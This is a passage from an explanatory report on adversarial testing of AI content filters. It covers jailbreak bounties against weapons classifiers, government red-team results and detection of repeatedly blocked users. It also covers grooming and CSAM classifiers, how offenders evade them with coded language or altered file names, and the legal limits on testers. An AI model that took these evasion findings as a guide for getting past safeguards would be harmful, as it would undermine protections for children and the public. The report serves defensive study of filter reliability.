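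But the cut may have reduced the count of high-risk vulnerabilities, which includes attacks that work on only six or seven questions. If those attacks earned less, participants had less reason to finish and report them, so the prize structure could explain part of the apparent improvement. Anthropic could have avoided this by randomly assigning attackers to the old and new filters under the same rules, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their four injury classifiers.

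### Professional attackers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models, often in cooperation with the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of this work. Staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. However, for requests about biological misuse, they needed 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The improvement may not extend to other subjects. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

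Several hours looks very short compared with the thousands of hours that bounty hunters spent to find one universal jailbreak or none. But the systems were often different, and some had much weaker safeguards. The institute's attackers also do this work full time and have their own software. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes them using a custom program to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. They got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

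Bounty totals and the institute's figure also count time differently. A bounty total includes the time of everyone who failed, whereas the institute's figure is the time its experts took to succeed. Tools and experience from earlier projects also make later ones faster, and timing that starts with each new model leaves out that preparation. A developer can use the institute's figure to judge how long a filter would delay a well-equipped group, and the bounty figures to judge how often a mixed crowd would succeed.

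Other testers have found large differences between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke two leading models for under $300 each but did not break two others.

### How bounty hunters differ from offenders

Anthropic chose its first bounty hunters partly for skill, so most of them probably knew more about jailbreaking than a typical offender. But it also chose them for ethics and had to pay enough to keep them interested. The first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is little for a security expert with other work. People with the best methods may have stayed away or stopped early. Experts with automated tools succeeded outside the later programme, which suggests that the bounty did not show everything skilled people could do.

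Unlike bounty hunters, offenders risk prosecution, but they also want the result the filter is meant to prevent. Its value to them has no set maximum, and some of that value remains even if someone else succeeds first, so some offenders will keep trying long after a bounty hunter would have given up.

Offenders may also struggle to tell whether an attack has worked. Anthropic points out that the automatic grader in its demonstration gave faster feedback than a real weapon-maker would get, since a weapon-maker could check an answer only by following it. Defenders largely lose this advantage when the forbidden text is itself the goal. Someone sending abuse, for example, can read it before sending and often sees at once whether it arrived.

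A large number of attackers can outweigh all these differences. If 20,000 users as skilled as the demonstration's participants each spent an hour a month on attacks, they would find about five universal jailbreaks a month, at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours.

Bounty hunters and offenders probably differ most in how they share the methods they find. A bounty hunter has a financial reason to hide a method from competitors but reports it to the company, which can then repair the filter. An offender can post the method in a forum or sell it, so that others don't have to search for one themselves. But a widely shared method is easier for the company to discover, so an offender who wants to keep using it has some reason to keep it secret.

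### Catching what gets past the filter

Because every tested system has had some failures, developers also need ways to find and repair them after release. Sharma and colleagues expected further testing to reveal more vulnerabilities and recommended using other defences alongside the classifiers. One such defence is to watch for people who are repeatedly blocked, because the failed attempts before a successful attack usually trigger the filter's alerts, even if the successful attack does not.

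Cunningham and colleagues used a simple signal of this kind to separate real attackers from people who had joined the bounty for free access to Claude. They counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, about a hundred times the refusal rate in ordinary traffic. A service could use similar information to decide whose activity to examine.

The number of blocks that should trigger action depends on the false alarm rate. If an ordinary user sends 1,000 messages a month and the filter wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.05%, the expected number of false alarms is $\mu=0.5$. The chance of at least $k$ in a month is approximately

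$$P(X\ge k)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!}$$

The chance of three or more false alarms in a month is 1.4%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.017%. Among a million such users, a rule that closed accounts after three blocked messages would wrongly close about 14,000 a month. Raising the limit to five would reduce that to about 170. An attacker who had 5% of messages blocked would reach five blocks after about a hundred messages.

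Some users trigger more false alarms than others. If a chemistry student's questions set off the filter 1% of the time, 1,000 questions would produce about ten false alarms, and the student would almost certainly lose the account. A person should therefore review the messages before the service closes an account, especially if the user has no easy way to appeal. On a service with 10 million messages a day, a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000 cases a day for review. Six reviewers could handle them at 30 seconds each, but an expert may need much longer to judge whether a scientific conversation is dangerous.

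Closing accounts works best against people who have to search for a method themselves. It works less well against people who can open new accounts cheaply, or who copy a working method and so may never trigger the filter. To catch copied methods, reviewers also need to check some of the conversations the filter allowed and follow up on reports from users and outside testers.

Once a developer knows about a new attack, the speed of the repair matters a great deal. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per month, and each works for an average of $R$ months before the developer repairs it. The share of the time during which at least one works is

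$$1-e^{-\lambda R}$$

If attackers find one method a month and defenders repair each after three days, that is about 10% of the time. If defenders take a month to discover and repair each one, it is 63%. Halving $R$ helps as much as halving the rate at which attackers find new methods, and it may be cheaper. The formula doesn't measure how many people use each method while it works, which depends on how widely its finder shares it.

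Fast repair is one of the main attractions of training classifiers from written rules. Anthropic says developers can quickly adapt the constitution to a new attack, generate fresh examples and retrain. It deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the public demonstration, so the results do not show how much quick repairs would have helped. According to The Indian Express, the UK institute's testers also pass their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

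A quick repair may train the filter to recognise only the style of one attack, so developers should try new variations of that attack before releasing an update. They also need to test the complete system, because Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier was right. They also warn that relying only on automated tests can produce a filter that does well only on those tests.

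Developers who receive many reports must also decide which to address first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has published a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that it covers attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Without a severity rating, a company that prioritises by number of reports could spend its time on many trivial jailbreaks while leaving a universal one unfixed.

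## Child-safety text filters: what adversarial tests have shown

Anthropic invited hundreds of people to attack its weapons filters and published the results. Published tests of child-safety filters are fewer and weaker. In one, a program made random changes to file names. In others, researchers ran classifiers on old chat logs, with no attacker. Companies with filters in daily use mostly report how many cases they found, which leaves out the cases they missed.

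### What the filters look for

Child-safety filters check several kinds of text. Some look for grooming in chat. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools, trains its text classifier on a wider range of messages. Its *Introducing Safer Predict* lists sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), requests for and trade in CSAM, sexual images that minors make of themselves, and talk of reaching and harming children offline. Other filters check file names or search terms, and AI companies screen users' prompts.

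Requests for personal details also matter, because a stranger may use them to move a child to a less supervised service. ROOST, an organisation that shares open safety tools, notes that such a request may contain no personal data, so a filter that looks only for addresses and phone numbers would miss it.

Much of the automated detection of abuse images uses matching instead of a classifier. PhotoDNA, for example, converts each image into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images people have confirmed as abusive. Thorn's *Today the Internet Is Safer* reports just under 2 million such matches in 2024. Levy and Robinson cite private tests in which PhotoDNA wrongly matched about 1 image in 50 billion and caught more than 99% of known images after ordinary editing. At that rate, a service with 10 million images a day would get one false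 match in about 14 years. Nobody was trying to defeat PhotoDNA in those tests. Researchers have shown that such hashes are vulnerable to attack, but Levy and Robinson knew of no real attack in over a decade of use.

A list of known examples is much less useful for text, because offenders can word the same request in many ways and a sentence that is innocent in one conversation may be predatory in another. The filter has to classify new text, so it can make all the mistakes described in earlier sections.

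### Why grooming is hard to detect

*Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of research up to December 2025, describes grooming as a progression from forming a relationship, through emotional manipulation and testing boundaries, to escalation. The early stages look much like ordinary friendship. An and colleagues criticise computing research for often reducing this process to a single fixed label.

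In *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?*, Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2022) measured how much seeing earlier messages helps a classifier. They used 24 chats between adults later convicted of grooming offences and adult decoys posing as children. An expert marked each of the offenders' 6,772 messages for eleven behaviours, such as building rapport or testing boundaries. The labelling took over 600 hours.

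The researchers then fine-tuned a language model to recognise each behaviour. Its average F1 was 50% with one message at a time as input and 56% with five. For rapport building, F1 rose from 61% to 81%. The single-message model had recognised compliments but missed everyday friendly questions that served the same purpose. Repeated pressure was also easier to recognise across five messages. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the researchers appear to have split the data message by message, so overlapping stretches of the same chat could have been in both training and test data.

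Cook and colleagues also measured how closely the single-message model agreed with two human raters. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raters reached 0.80 with each other, but only 0.59 and 0.65 with the model. The second rater was checking the model's own answers, which, if anything, should have raised that rater's agreement with the model.

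Every message the model had to label came from an offender. The results therefore show how well the model distinguished between grooming behaviours, but not how often it would mistake a friendly conversation between two children for grooming. A filter that treated all rapport building as suspicious would flag a large share of ordinary chat.

Priya Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied users whose messages the gaming platform's moderation system had already flagged. These users kept sending harmful messages and used many different techniques to evade the system.

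### Indirect and coded speech

Two studies from Purdue University examined which grooming messages classifiers get wrong. Both used offenders' chats with real victims, police officers and decoys. Annotators had scored the chats for twelve grooming strategies, with 0 for absent, 0.5 for partly present and 1 for fully present.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, added up the scores in each stretch of four messages. They converted the total $o$ into three levels of risk using

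$$\mu_{\text{moderate}}=\varphi(o-0.2)^{0.2},\qquad \mu_{\text{significant}}=\varphi(o-1),\qquad \mu_{\text{severe}}=\varphi(o-2)^2$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. Each stretch belongs to the most serious level whose value exceeds 0.5. This rule cannot work as printed, because $\varphi$ never rises above 0.4 and so no stretch could reach the upper two levels. The researchers presumably rescaled the curves, but the exact boundaries are unclear. In general, more strategies meant a higher level.

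Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned three language models separately on each group's chats. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models.

| Risk level | Police | Victims | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 83% to 84% | 89% to 90% | 83% to 86% |
| Significant | 46% to 49% | 39% to 43% | 26% to 27% |
| Severe | 53% to 82% | 68% to 74% | 67% to 71% |

(The 53% is probably a misprint, since that model's overall average implies about 80%.)

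The models did worst on the middle level, perhaps partly because they could confuse it with the levels on either side. Bihani and Rayz attribute many errors to indirect approaches and coded language in messages that contain nothing openly sexual. They also found that such messages contained more words missing from the models' vocabulary.

Unknown words made up 31% of the decoy chats, 27% of the police chats and 21% of the victims' chats. The high share in decoy chats fits the models' low scores on them. But the models did slightly better overall on police chats than on victims' chats, which had fewer unknown words. The researchers did not report replacing the coded words with plain ones to see whether the errors went away, so the idea that these words caused the errors is plausible but untested.

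In the other study, *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) trained a model to predict the total strategy score for each stretch of three messages. Its mean squared error was between 1.2 and 1.9 at the two lower levels of risk. At the severe level it was 6.6 for police chats, 7.8 for decoy chats and 9.1 for victim chats. The square root of 9.1 is about 3, so in severe-risk victim chats the model was typically wrong by the equivalent of three full strategies. That is a large error, since Bihani and Rayz found at most five strategies together in their four-message stretches.

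Here too, the researchers found that many of the worst errors involved indirect manipulation without explicit language. Training the model to minimise squared error may also contribute, because it tends to pull predictions for unusual cases towards the average. The model would probably underestimate rare, high scores even if the language were plain.

Both papers warn that a model trained on decoy or police chats may not work for real victims. The concern is reasonable, but neither paper reports training a model on one group and testing it on another, which would measure the problem directly. Like Cook and colleagues, the Purdue researchers tested only on grooming conversations, so their results include no false alarm rate for ordinary chat.

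One advantage of these studies over the experiments with contractors is that the disguised language came from real offenders. But the offenders were talking to someone they believed was a child, and they could not try again after one of these classifiers caught them. The failures therefore show what classifiers miss before offenders adapt to them.

### Simulated attacks on a file-name filter

In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) tested a filter against deliberate changes. The filter classifies a file by its path (its name and the folders it is in) without opening it. Researchers can hold file paths without the legal restrictions that apply to the images.

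The data came from Project VIC International, a nonprofit, and contained 1,010,000 file paths from 55,312 storage systems. The researchers counted 292,552 of the paths as forbidden, but only 33,901 were labeled as CSAM. Most of the others came from a category for exploitative material and images in which age was hard to judge. The researchers put all the paths from each storage system into either the training set or the test set, so the filter could not score better by learning one owner's naming habits.

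The best filter was a small neural network that read each path character by character. Its recall and precision were both 94%, though precision would be much lower on a service where far fewer than 29% of files are forbidden.

For the adversarial test, a program changed the forbidden paths without seeing the filter's output. The researchers limited the changes because offenders use file names to tell each other what a file contains, so an unreadable name is of little use to them.

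In one version, the program replaced characters at random. Changing 15% of the characters raised the best filter's miss rate from about 6% to about 13%, and changing 20% raised it to about 16%. In the other version, the program changed one character in up to four words from a list of words associated with forbidden paths, and the best filter's miss rate barely rose.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the filter is hard to evade without seeing its output. Their test supports this only for random changes, because no person chose the changes or learned from failed attempts. Howe and colleagues found with other classifiers that resistance to a weak attack may give little protection against a stronger one. The averages also don't show some serious failures, in which a single change drastically lowered the filter's score.

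The researchers separately measured false alarms on about 105,000 harmless paths from public web pages.

| Threshold | False positives, Windows paths | False positives, Linux paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 24% |
| 0.85 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.95 | Under 0.1% | About 0.1% |

The paper calls the filter ready for deployment and highlights its 94% recall and 0.5% false positive rate. However, the recall appears to have been measured at the usual threshold of 0.5, while the low false positive rate requires a threshold of 0.85. Pereira and colleagues say it "seems reasonable to believe" that recall remains good above 0.8, but they do not report it. A higher threshold would also make the filter more likely to miss the altered paths. The evidence for Anthropic's first weapons filter had a similar gap, because people tested it at a much stricter setting than ordinary users could have tolerated.

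### Filters in daily use

Most published information about child-safety filters in use comes from the organisations that make or run them. Thorn says its text classifier analyses conversations line by line, uses the context of the whole exchange, and gives separate risk scores for categories such as sextortion and CSAM. Hive, which offers the classifier to its customers, describes a later addition for detecting grooming. Thorn also says the classifier processed more than 3 million lines of text in 2024, which measures how much it was used but not how accurate it was.

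Roblox users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, according to *Open Sourcing Roblox Sentinel* (Roblox, 2025). The company's system, Sentinel, converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the embedding with two collections, one of chat from users with a clean record and one of about 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children. A message closer to the second collection gets a higher risk score.

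Sentinel then looks at the pattern of each user's scores over time. An average would hide a few worrying messages among many harmless ones, so Roblox uses skewness, which measures how far a small number of extreme values stretch a distribution to one side. If each message scores either 0 or 1, and a share $p$ of them score 1, the standard formula reduces to

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

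Five high scores in 100 messages give a skewness of 4.1, and so do 50 in 1,000, so users don't look worse just for sending more messages. But one high score in 500 harmless messages gives 22, so skewness alone would flag a user over a single odd message. Roblox says that one message is not enough to send a user for human review, so Sentinel must also account for the amount of evidence.

Trained analysts review the users Sentinel flags. Roblox says Sentinel helped it send about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* gives a newer company figure of nearly 70% for the year to 7 August 2026.

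These percentages don't measure how many cases were missed. If Sentinel finds 350 cases and all other methods find 650, its share is 35% whether another 100 cases or another 10,000 are missed. The rise to 70% could mean that Sentinel improved, that other methods found fewer cases, or both. Roblox's 2025 post gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for Sentinel.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of their usefulness. Roblox (2026) told US Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that it had changed its reports after NCMEC asked for clearer and faster identification of one type of exploitation.

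The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers voluntary scanning by messaging companies. Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the scanning of private messages, takes from it an error rate of 13% to 20% for flagging grooming or new CSAM, but says that German police and a former EU commissioner put the true rate at 50% to 75%. These figures probably give the share of flags that were wrong, in which case they measure precision and not how much abuse the filters missed.

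### Offenders who try to look normal

Levy and Robinson argue that some classifiers will have trouble detecting grooming because the offender's main task is to seem normal to the victim. They compare groomers with the spam and scam accounts that Facebook detects by machine learning. A spammer has to reach thousands of people, which leaves a pattern that is hard to hide, but a groomer needs only a few contacts and tries to seem like an ordinary friend to each of them. If that works, the account is likely to look ordinary to a classifier too, even if the groomer never meant to evade one.

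Levy and Robinson add that a visible change in behaviour may come only after serious harm, and that a platform may not learn of a new method until someone reports it or the police arrest an offender. Facebook's system for detecting spam and scams, an easier problem, found only half of the abusive accounts when it was set so that 95% of its flags were correct. Levy and Robinson expect worse results for child abuse, partly because offenders' accounts are far rarer.

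This argument is about classifiers that see only metadata, such as who contacts whom and how often. Levy and Robinson do not apply it to every text filter, and their own proposal uses language models on people's devices to detect grooming. A groomer may keep an account's activity looking normal but must eventually ask for something that a friend usually would not. In Cook and colleagues' study, the model missed everyday rapport building but often recognised offenders' attempts to find out whether a parent was present. The argument therefore seems stronger for the early stages of grooming than for the later ones.

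Systems that combine signals over time might close part of this gap by detecting a series of slightly unusual messages before any explicit request. Roblox says Sentinel often finds cases before anyone files an abuse report. If so, at least some groomers can be distinguished from ordinary users. But Levy and Robinson were writing about competent groomers, and those Sentinel catches may be the careless ones. Sentinel also compares messages with past violations. Roblox says it can recognise new patterns that do not match those examples exactly, but a completely new approach might go unnoticed until moderators found a case by other means.

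An operator could test this on old cases that came to light without Sentinel, for example through the police. The operator would run Sentinel on each conversation from the beginning and record whether it raised a flag, and how long before the first serious harm. Running it on ordinary conversations too would give the false alarm rate. ROOST says the second version of Sentinel includes tools for evaluating it on a team's own labelled data. The sample of old cases would still be incomplete, because many victims never report what happened and some do not realise at the time that it is abuse.

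### Whether human attacks have made these filters more reliable

Two searches of research papers from mid-2024 onwards found no study showing that repeated attacks by people had made a deployed child-safety filter more reliable. The searches were brief, so such a study may exist, and companies may have unpublished results.

The closest published example is Roblox's filter for personal details. In 2025 Roblox reported that the first version had an F1 of 94% on live data and a recall of 98% in English. Roblox reports that the second version raised F1 from 63.41% to 90.52% on an updated internal test. The developers had used automated red-teaming to find and repair weaknesses, but they also let the filter read the surrounding conversation and expanded its training from 17 languages to 189. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed. F1 also depends heavily on the test,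 since the first version scored 94% on live data and 63% on the internal test.

Sentinel's updates resemble rounds of attack and retraining in that analysts' decisions on real cases supply new examples. However, the analysts review cases Sentinel has flagged, while red-teamers collect cases a filter has missed. Learning mostly from flagged cases could make Sentinel better at classifying familiar behaviour without helping it detect the kinds it misses.

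The hate-speech experiments are most relevant to child-safety filters that judge short texts, such as requests for personal details or sexual writing about minors. Developers of these filters can expect human attackers to find misses that ordinary tests do not, and can expect retraining to make similar attacks harder. They can also expect new disguises to work at first, as emoji did against a hate-speech filter after four rounds of training on text. They can't infer from these experiments how much retraining will help, because the improvement depended on the attackers, the rules and the filter. They also can't infer how retraining will affect false alarms, because that effect varied even among the hate-speech and offensive-language projects.

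Anthropic's weapons filters are the closest comparison for child-safety filters on requests to AI systems. In both cases the company can check the user's request and the system's answer together, which probably helps child-safety filters as it helped the weapons filters. Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks does not suit child safety, where a single abusive story or image is already a serious failure. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) warns that offenders quickly discover new jailbreaks, so a good test result may soon be out of date.

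In the injury experiment, training on attacks doubled the time contractors needed to find a miss but did not measurably change the miss rate on ordinary stories. A child-safety filter that takes longer to break may likewise be no better at catching offenders who don't try to evade it.

None of these experiments resembles grooming that lasts for weeks. Even the offensive-language classifier that had survived three rounds of single-message attacks became easier to beat when workers could reply to a conversation. In longer conversations, more of the meaning can depend on several messages read together. A contractor could write a grooming conversation, but would be trying only to fool the filter, because there would be no child to win over. According to Levy and Robinson, a real groomer puts most of the effort into gaining the child's trust, and the grooming is disguised as a result.

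## Testing child-safety filters within the law and without harming the testers

The experiments in earlier sections mostly followed the same steps. People wrote forbidden text, researchers stored whatever fooled the filter, other people read it to confirm the label, and developers retrained the filter on it. For text about injury, this produced a large file of unpleasant fiction. Following the same steps for child sexual abuse can mean creating, possessing and distributing illegal material, and the testers have to spend their working days inventing or reading about the abuse of children.

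The legal problem depends on what the filter screens. If it screens messages between people, only the test text might be illegal. If it guards an AI system that produces images or stories, every successful attack also creates new abuse material.

Using AI-generated images instead of real ones does not solve this. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that such images should not be treated as harmless just because no child was abused to make them. Offenders have used AI to make images of known survivors and of children who had not previously been abused, and to help with grooming and sexual extortion.

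### What testers risk in the United States

Engineers usually test an image model by prompting it for harmful content and examining the output. They cannot do this for CSAM because generating it is illegal in the US whatever the purpose, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release about MIT research.

US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so a written story or a mock grooming chat falls outside that definition. Text can still be illegal if it is obscene, which depends partly on how a jury sees community standards. Messages meant to lure a child into sexual activity are also a crime, but no child is involved when two adult contractors act out a conversation. Testers of text filters therefore seem to have more legal freedom than testers of image generators, though a cautious company may not want to rely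 on a jury's judgement.

Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, as saying that companies are afraid to test because current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. According to her Stanford HAI profile page, *Riana Pfefferkorn*, she called in January 2026 for immediate Congressional hearings on a safe harbour for testers, meaning a legal guarantee against prosecution. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had just been producing sexualised images of children at users' request.

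Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas and other states have exempted adversarial testing from their laws on possessing CSAM. Testers there are still subject to the stricter federal laws. Pfefferkorn thinks a narrow federal safe harbour would help most, but the Justice Department could also publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy for good-faith security researchers.

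A letter would be quicker than a new law, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it would not bind state prosecutors. Either one would also have to exclude offenders who claim to be testing. One solution, which the UK has chosen, is to approve testers by name before they start.

### The UK's authorised testers

In November 2025 the UK government announced that technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes "authorised testers" who would check models before release. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the law either blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not tell when a safeguard failed or whether a fix had worked.

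Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) came into force on 29 June 2026, but it does not protect anyone yet. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the minister must then authorise each tester. The minister does not appear to have made any regulations so far.

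The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and let the minister suspend or withdraw it. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government wanted this last power because the material is sensitive and an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety rules.

The defence could cover text as well as images. The Act's list of offences includes publishing an obscene article, sending indecent messages over a public network, and possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. A tester who got a chatbot to give such advice and saved the answer might possess such a manual. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) also extends the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent.

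However, the definition of testing is narrower than the list of offences. It covers only technology that people may have made or adapted to create prohibited material, or might use to create it or help create it. An AI chatbot fits that description, and a tester could reasonably treat the chatbot and its filter as one system. But a filter that looks for grooming in messages between people doesn't create anything, so the new defence may not protect people who test such filters unless the regulations or the courts give the definition a broad meaning.

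The *Online Safety Act 2023* provides another defence, which covers the publication of obscene articles by staff of Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, and by people assisting it with its online safety work. A company testing its own filter on its own initiative would not obviously qualify.

People who study image models will soon face a further restriction. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, says that AI-generated abuse images were already illegal but models optimised to make them were not. The Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years. It had not come into force by late August 2026. People who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence but must prove it.

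### New duties to detect, and the position in the EU

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom finalised rules that would require more automated detection. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that large platforms would have to look for previously unseen CSAM, but only in publicly shared content. If Parliament approves the rules, they would take effect in February 2027.

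Under these rules, a platform that cannot read a group's encrypted messages may judge the whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a British police report. Offenders can change a coded term as soon as they learn that platforms look for it, so a list that worked well on last year's groups may miss this year's.

Platforms would also have to permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM or grooming children. Ofcom plans exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images, since someone might send CSAM to harass the recipient. A platform that relied on a text filter to identify groomers could similarly ban innocent people, so its testers should try to cause false alarms as well as misses.

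Ofcom does not appear to require adversarial testing. The summary by SCL, the UK's Society for Computers and Law, covers detection tools, bans and protections against grooming but mentions no such requirement. In an earlier bulletin, Ofcom (2025) said that services should adopt tools for detecting new child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "where these are accurate and effective". A tool could meet that standard when tested on old cases and still fail against someone trying to evade it.

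According to SCL, Ofcom is considering directing certain services to use specific technologies, and plans to consult on this next year. If many platforms used the same filter, an offender who found a way past it on one could use the same method on all of them. Adversarial testing before Ofcom issued such a direction would therefore be much more useful than a test by any single platform.

The new rules also extend the matching of known child sexual abuse images to more sites. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such images, says in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that its evidence helped shape this change. Even with matching, classifiers still need to be tested on new material.

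A temporary exception to EU privacy law allowed messaging companies to scan for abuse voluntarily. It has lapsed, and the IWF is campaigning to restore it. Without it, companies have a weaker legal basis for scanning private messages, and so for collecting the real cases they would need to test a filter.

Under the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, the material that member states must ban is visual, which leaves most questions about text to national law. The directive allows but does not require countries to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. A company that tests a filter in several EU countries may therefore need legal advice in each.

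### Harmless stand-ins and separate parts

One way to avoid these problems is to test on a different subject, as Redwood did with injuries in stories. This lets testers compare methods of attack, find out how quickly retraining stops helping, and practise measuring how long it takes to break a filter, without using illegal material.

A stand-in for grooming should have a similar structure. For example, one adult could spend two weeks trying to win another's trust and get them to reveal a secret agreed on beforehand, while a filter checked the messages for manipulation. This would show whether the filter could detect manipulation that develops slowly over many messages. It would not show how often the filter misses real grooming, because adults write differently from children and a volunteer tries less hard than an offender.

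Another option is to split the forbidden concept into lawful parts. Sexual writing about a child combines a sexual subject with a person who is under age. A tester can measure how well a filter recognises sexual content in writing about adults, and how well it recognises a child's age in harmless stories. If the filter has to recognise both parts to block a text, and misses them at rates $m_a$ and $m_s$, its miss rate $m$ on the combination lies within

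$$\max(m_a,m_s)\;\le\; m\;\le\; m_a+m_s$$

With miss rates of 5% for age and 8% for sexual content, the combined miss rate would be between 8% and 13%, or 12.6% if the errors were independent.

The range holds only if the filter recognises each part as well in combination as it does alone, which may not be true. A writer who hides a character's age is probably hiding the sexual content too, and each part may be harder to recognise when the other is also disguised. The calculation also requires a separate result for each part, which many filters do not give.

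False alarms are easier to test because plenty of lawful text mentions both children and sex without being abusive, such as sex education material, survivors' accounts and news reports of trials. A filter that blocks these has probably learned to react to the combination of topics, and would silence some of the people it is meant to protect.

*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends tests that stay within the law and reflect how offenders actually misuse systems. Testing with stand-ins or separate parts is legal but less realistic, so testers also need some evidence from real cases.

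### Letting authorised bodies run the test

Some organisations can lawfully hold material that developers cannot. A developer can give such an organisation the filter, with the threshold already fixed, and receive only the numbers of misses and false alarms. The test then uses real offenders' language, and the texts don't have to leave the organisation. Pereira and colleagues' file-name filter relied on a related arrangement, in which the training data came from an organisation that works with abuse investigations.

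This gives a more realistic miss rate than a stand-in, but it is much less useful for fixing the filter, because a developer who learns only that it missed 40 of 1,000 texts does not know what those 40 had in common. Staff at the authorised body could sort the misses into general kinds, and the developer could then write lawful texts with the same features. If the developer submits many slightly different versions of the filter and keeps the one with the best score, that score will partly reflect luck, so the body should hold back some texts for a final test.

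Testing on old cases also does not measure how well the filter resists attackers who adapt their texts to it. To measure that, the body would need its own staff, with legal protection, to write new texts and see the filter's verdicts.

### Learning from real misses

A platform can also study real misses reported by users or the police. Cleared staff read each conversation and work out why the filter let it through. These misses show disguises that offenders used, including ones no contractor would have thought of. Studying them also doesn't require anyone to write new abuse material.

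The platform can use the same cases for a rough estimate of how many others it has missed. If the filter finds $n_1$ cases, users report $n_2$, and $b$ cases appear in both groups, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1n_2}{b}$$

Suppose the filter finds 400 cases and users report 100, of which the filter had already found 40. The filter caught 40% of the reported cases. If it caught the same share of all cases, there were about 1,000 cases in total, and it missed about 600.

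The estimate assumes that the filter is equally likely to find reported and unreported cases. But the grooming cases that victims do not report may also be those in which the offender seemed most like a friend, which would be the hardest for a filter to detect. The true number of misses would then be higher than 600. The estimate is still more informative than a count of cases found, because it uses evidence from outside the filter.

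To use it, the platform has to record whether the filter had flagged a conversation before the user reported it. It should also count only cases that reviewers have confirmed, because false alarms in $n_1$ would make the total too high.

### Testing a model without producing anything

Researchers at MIT and Thorn, led by Vinith Suriyakumar, have found a way to check some image models without generating images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes the method, which examines LoRA adapters. An adapter is a small set of changes that specialises an existing model, for instance in watercolours or a particular person's face. For a layer of the model with weights $W$, the adapted weights are

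$$W'=W+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables of numbers than $W$. Offenders can use the same technique to specialise a model in abuse images.

The researchers feed random numbers into the adapted model and record its internal responses at several points. They average these responses into a signature of how the adapter has changed the model's calculations. They call this Gaussian probing, after the bell-shaped distribution the random numbers follow. They never give the model a prompt or run it to the end, so it never makes an image.

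The researchers first tried the method on lawful adapters they had trained themselves, some for pornography and some for harmless images. They then tested it on adapters from public websites and on CSAM adapters they accessed through authorised bodies. The method worked on the CSAM adapters as well as on the lawful stand-ins. It was also less sensitive to superficial features of how an adapter was trained than methods that look only at the weights.

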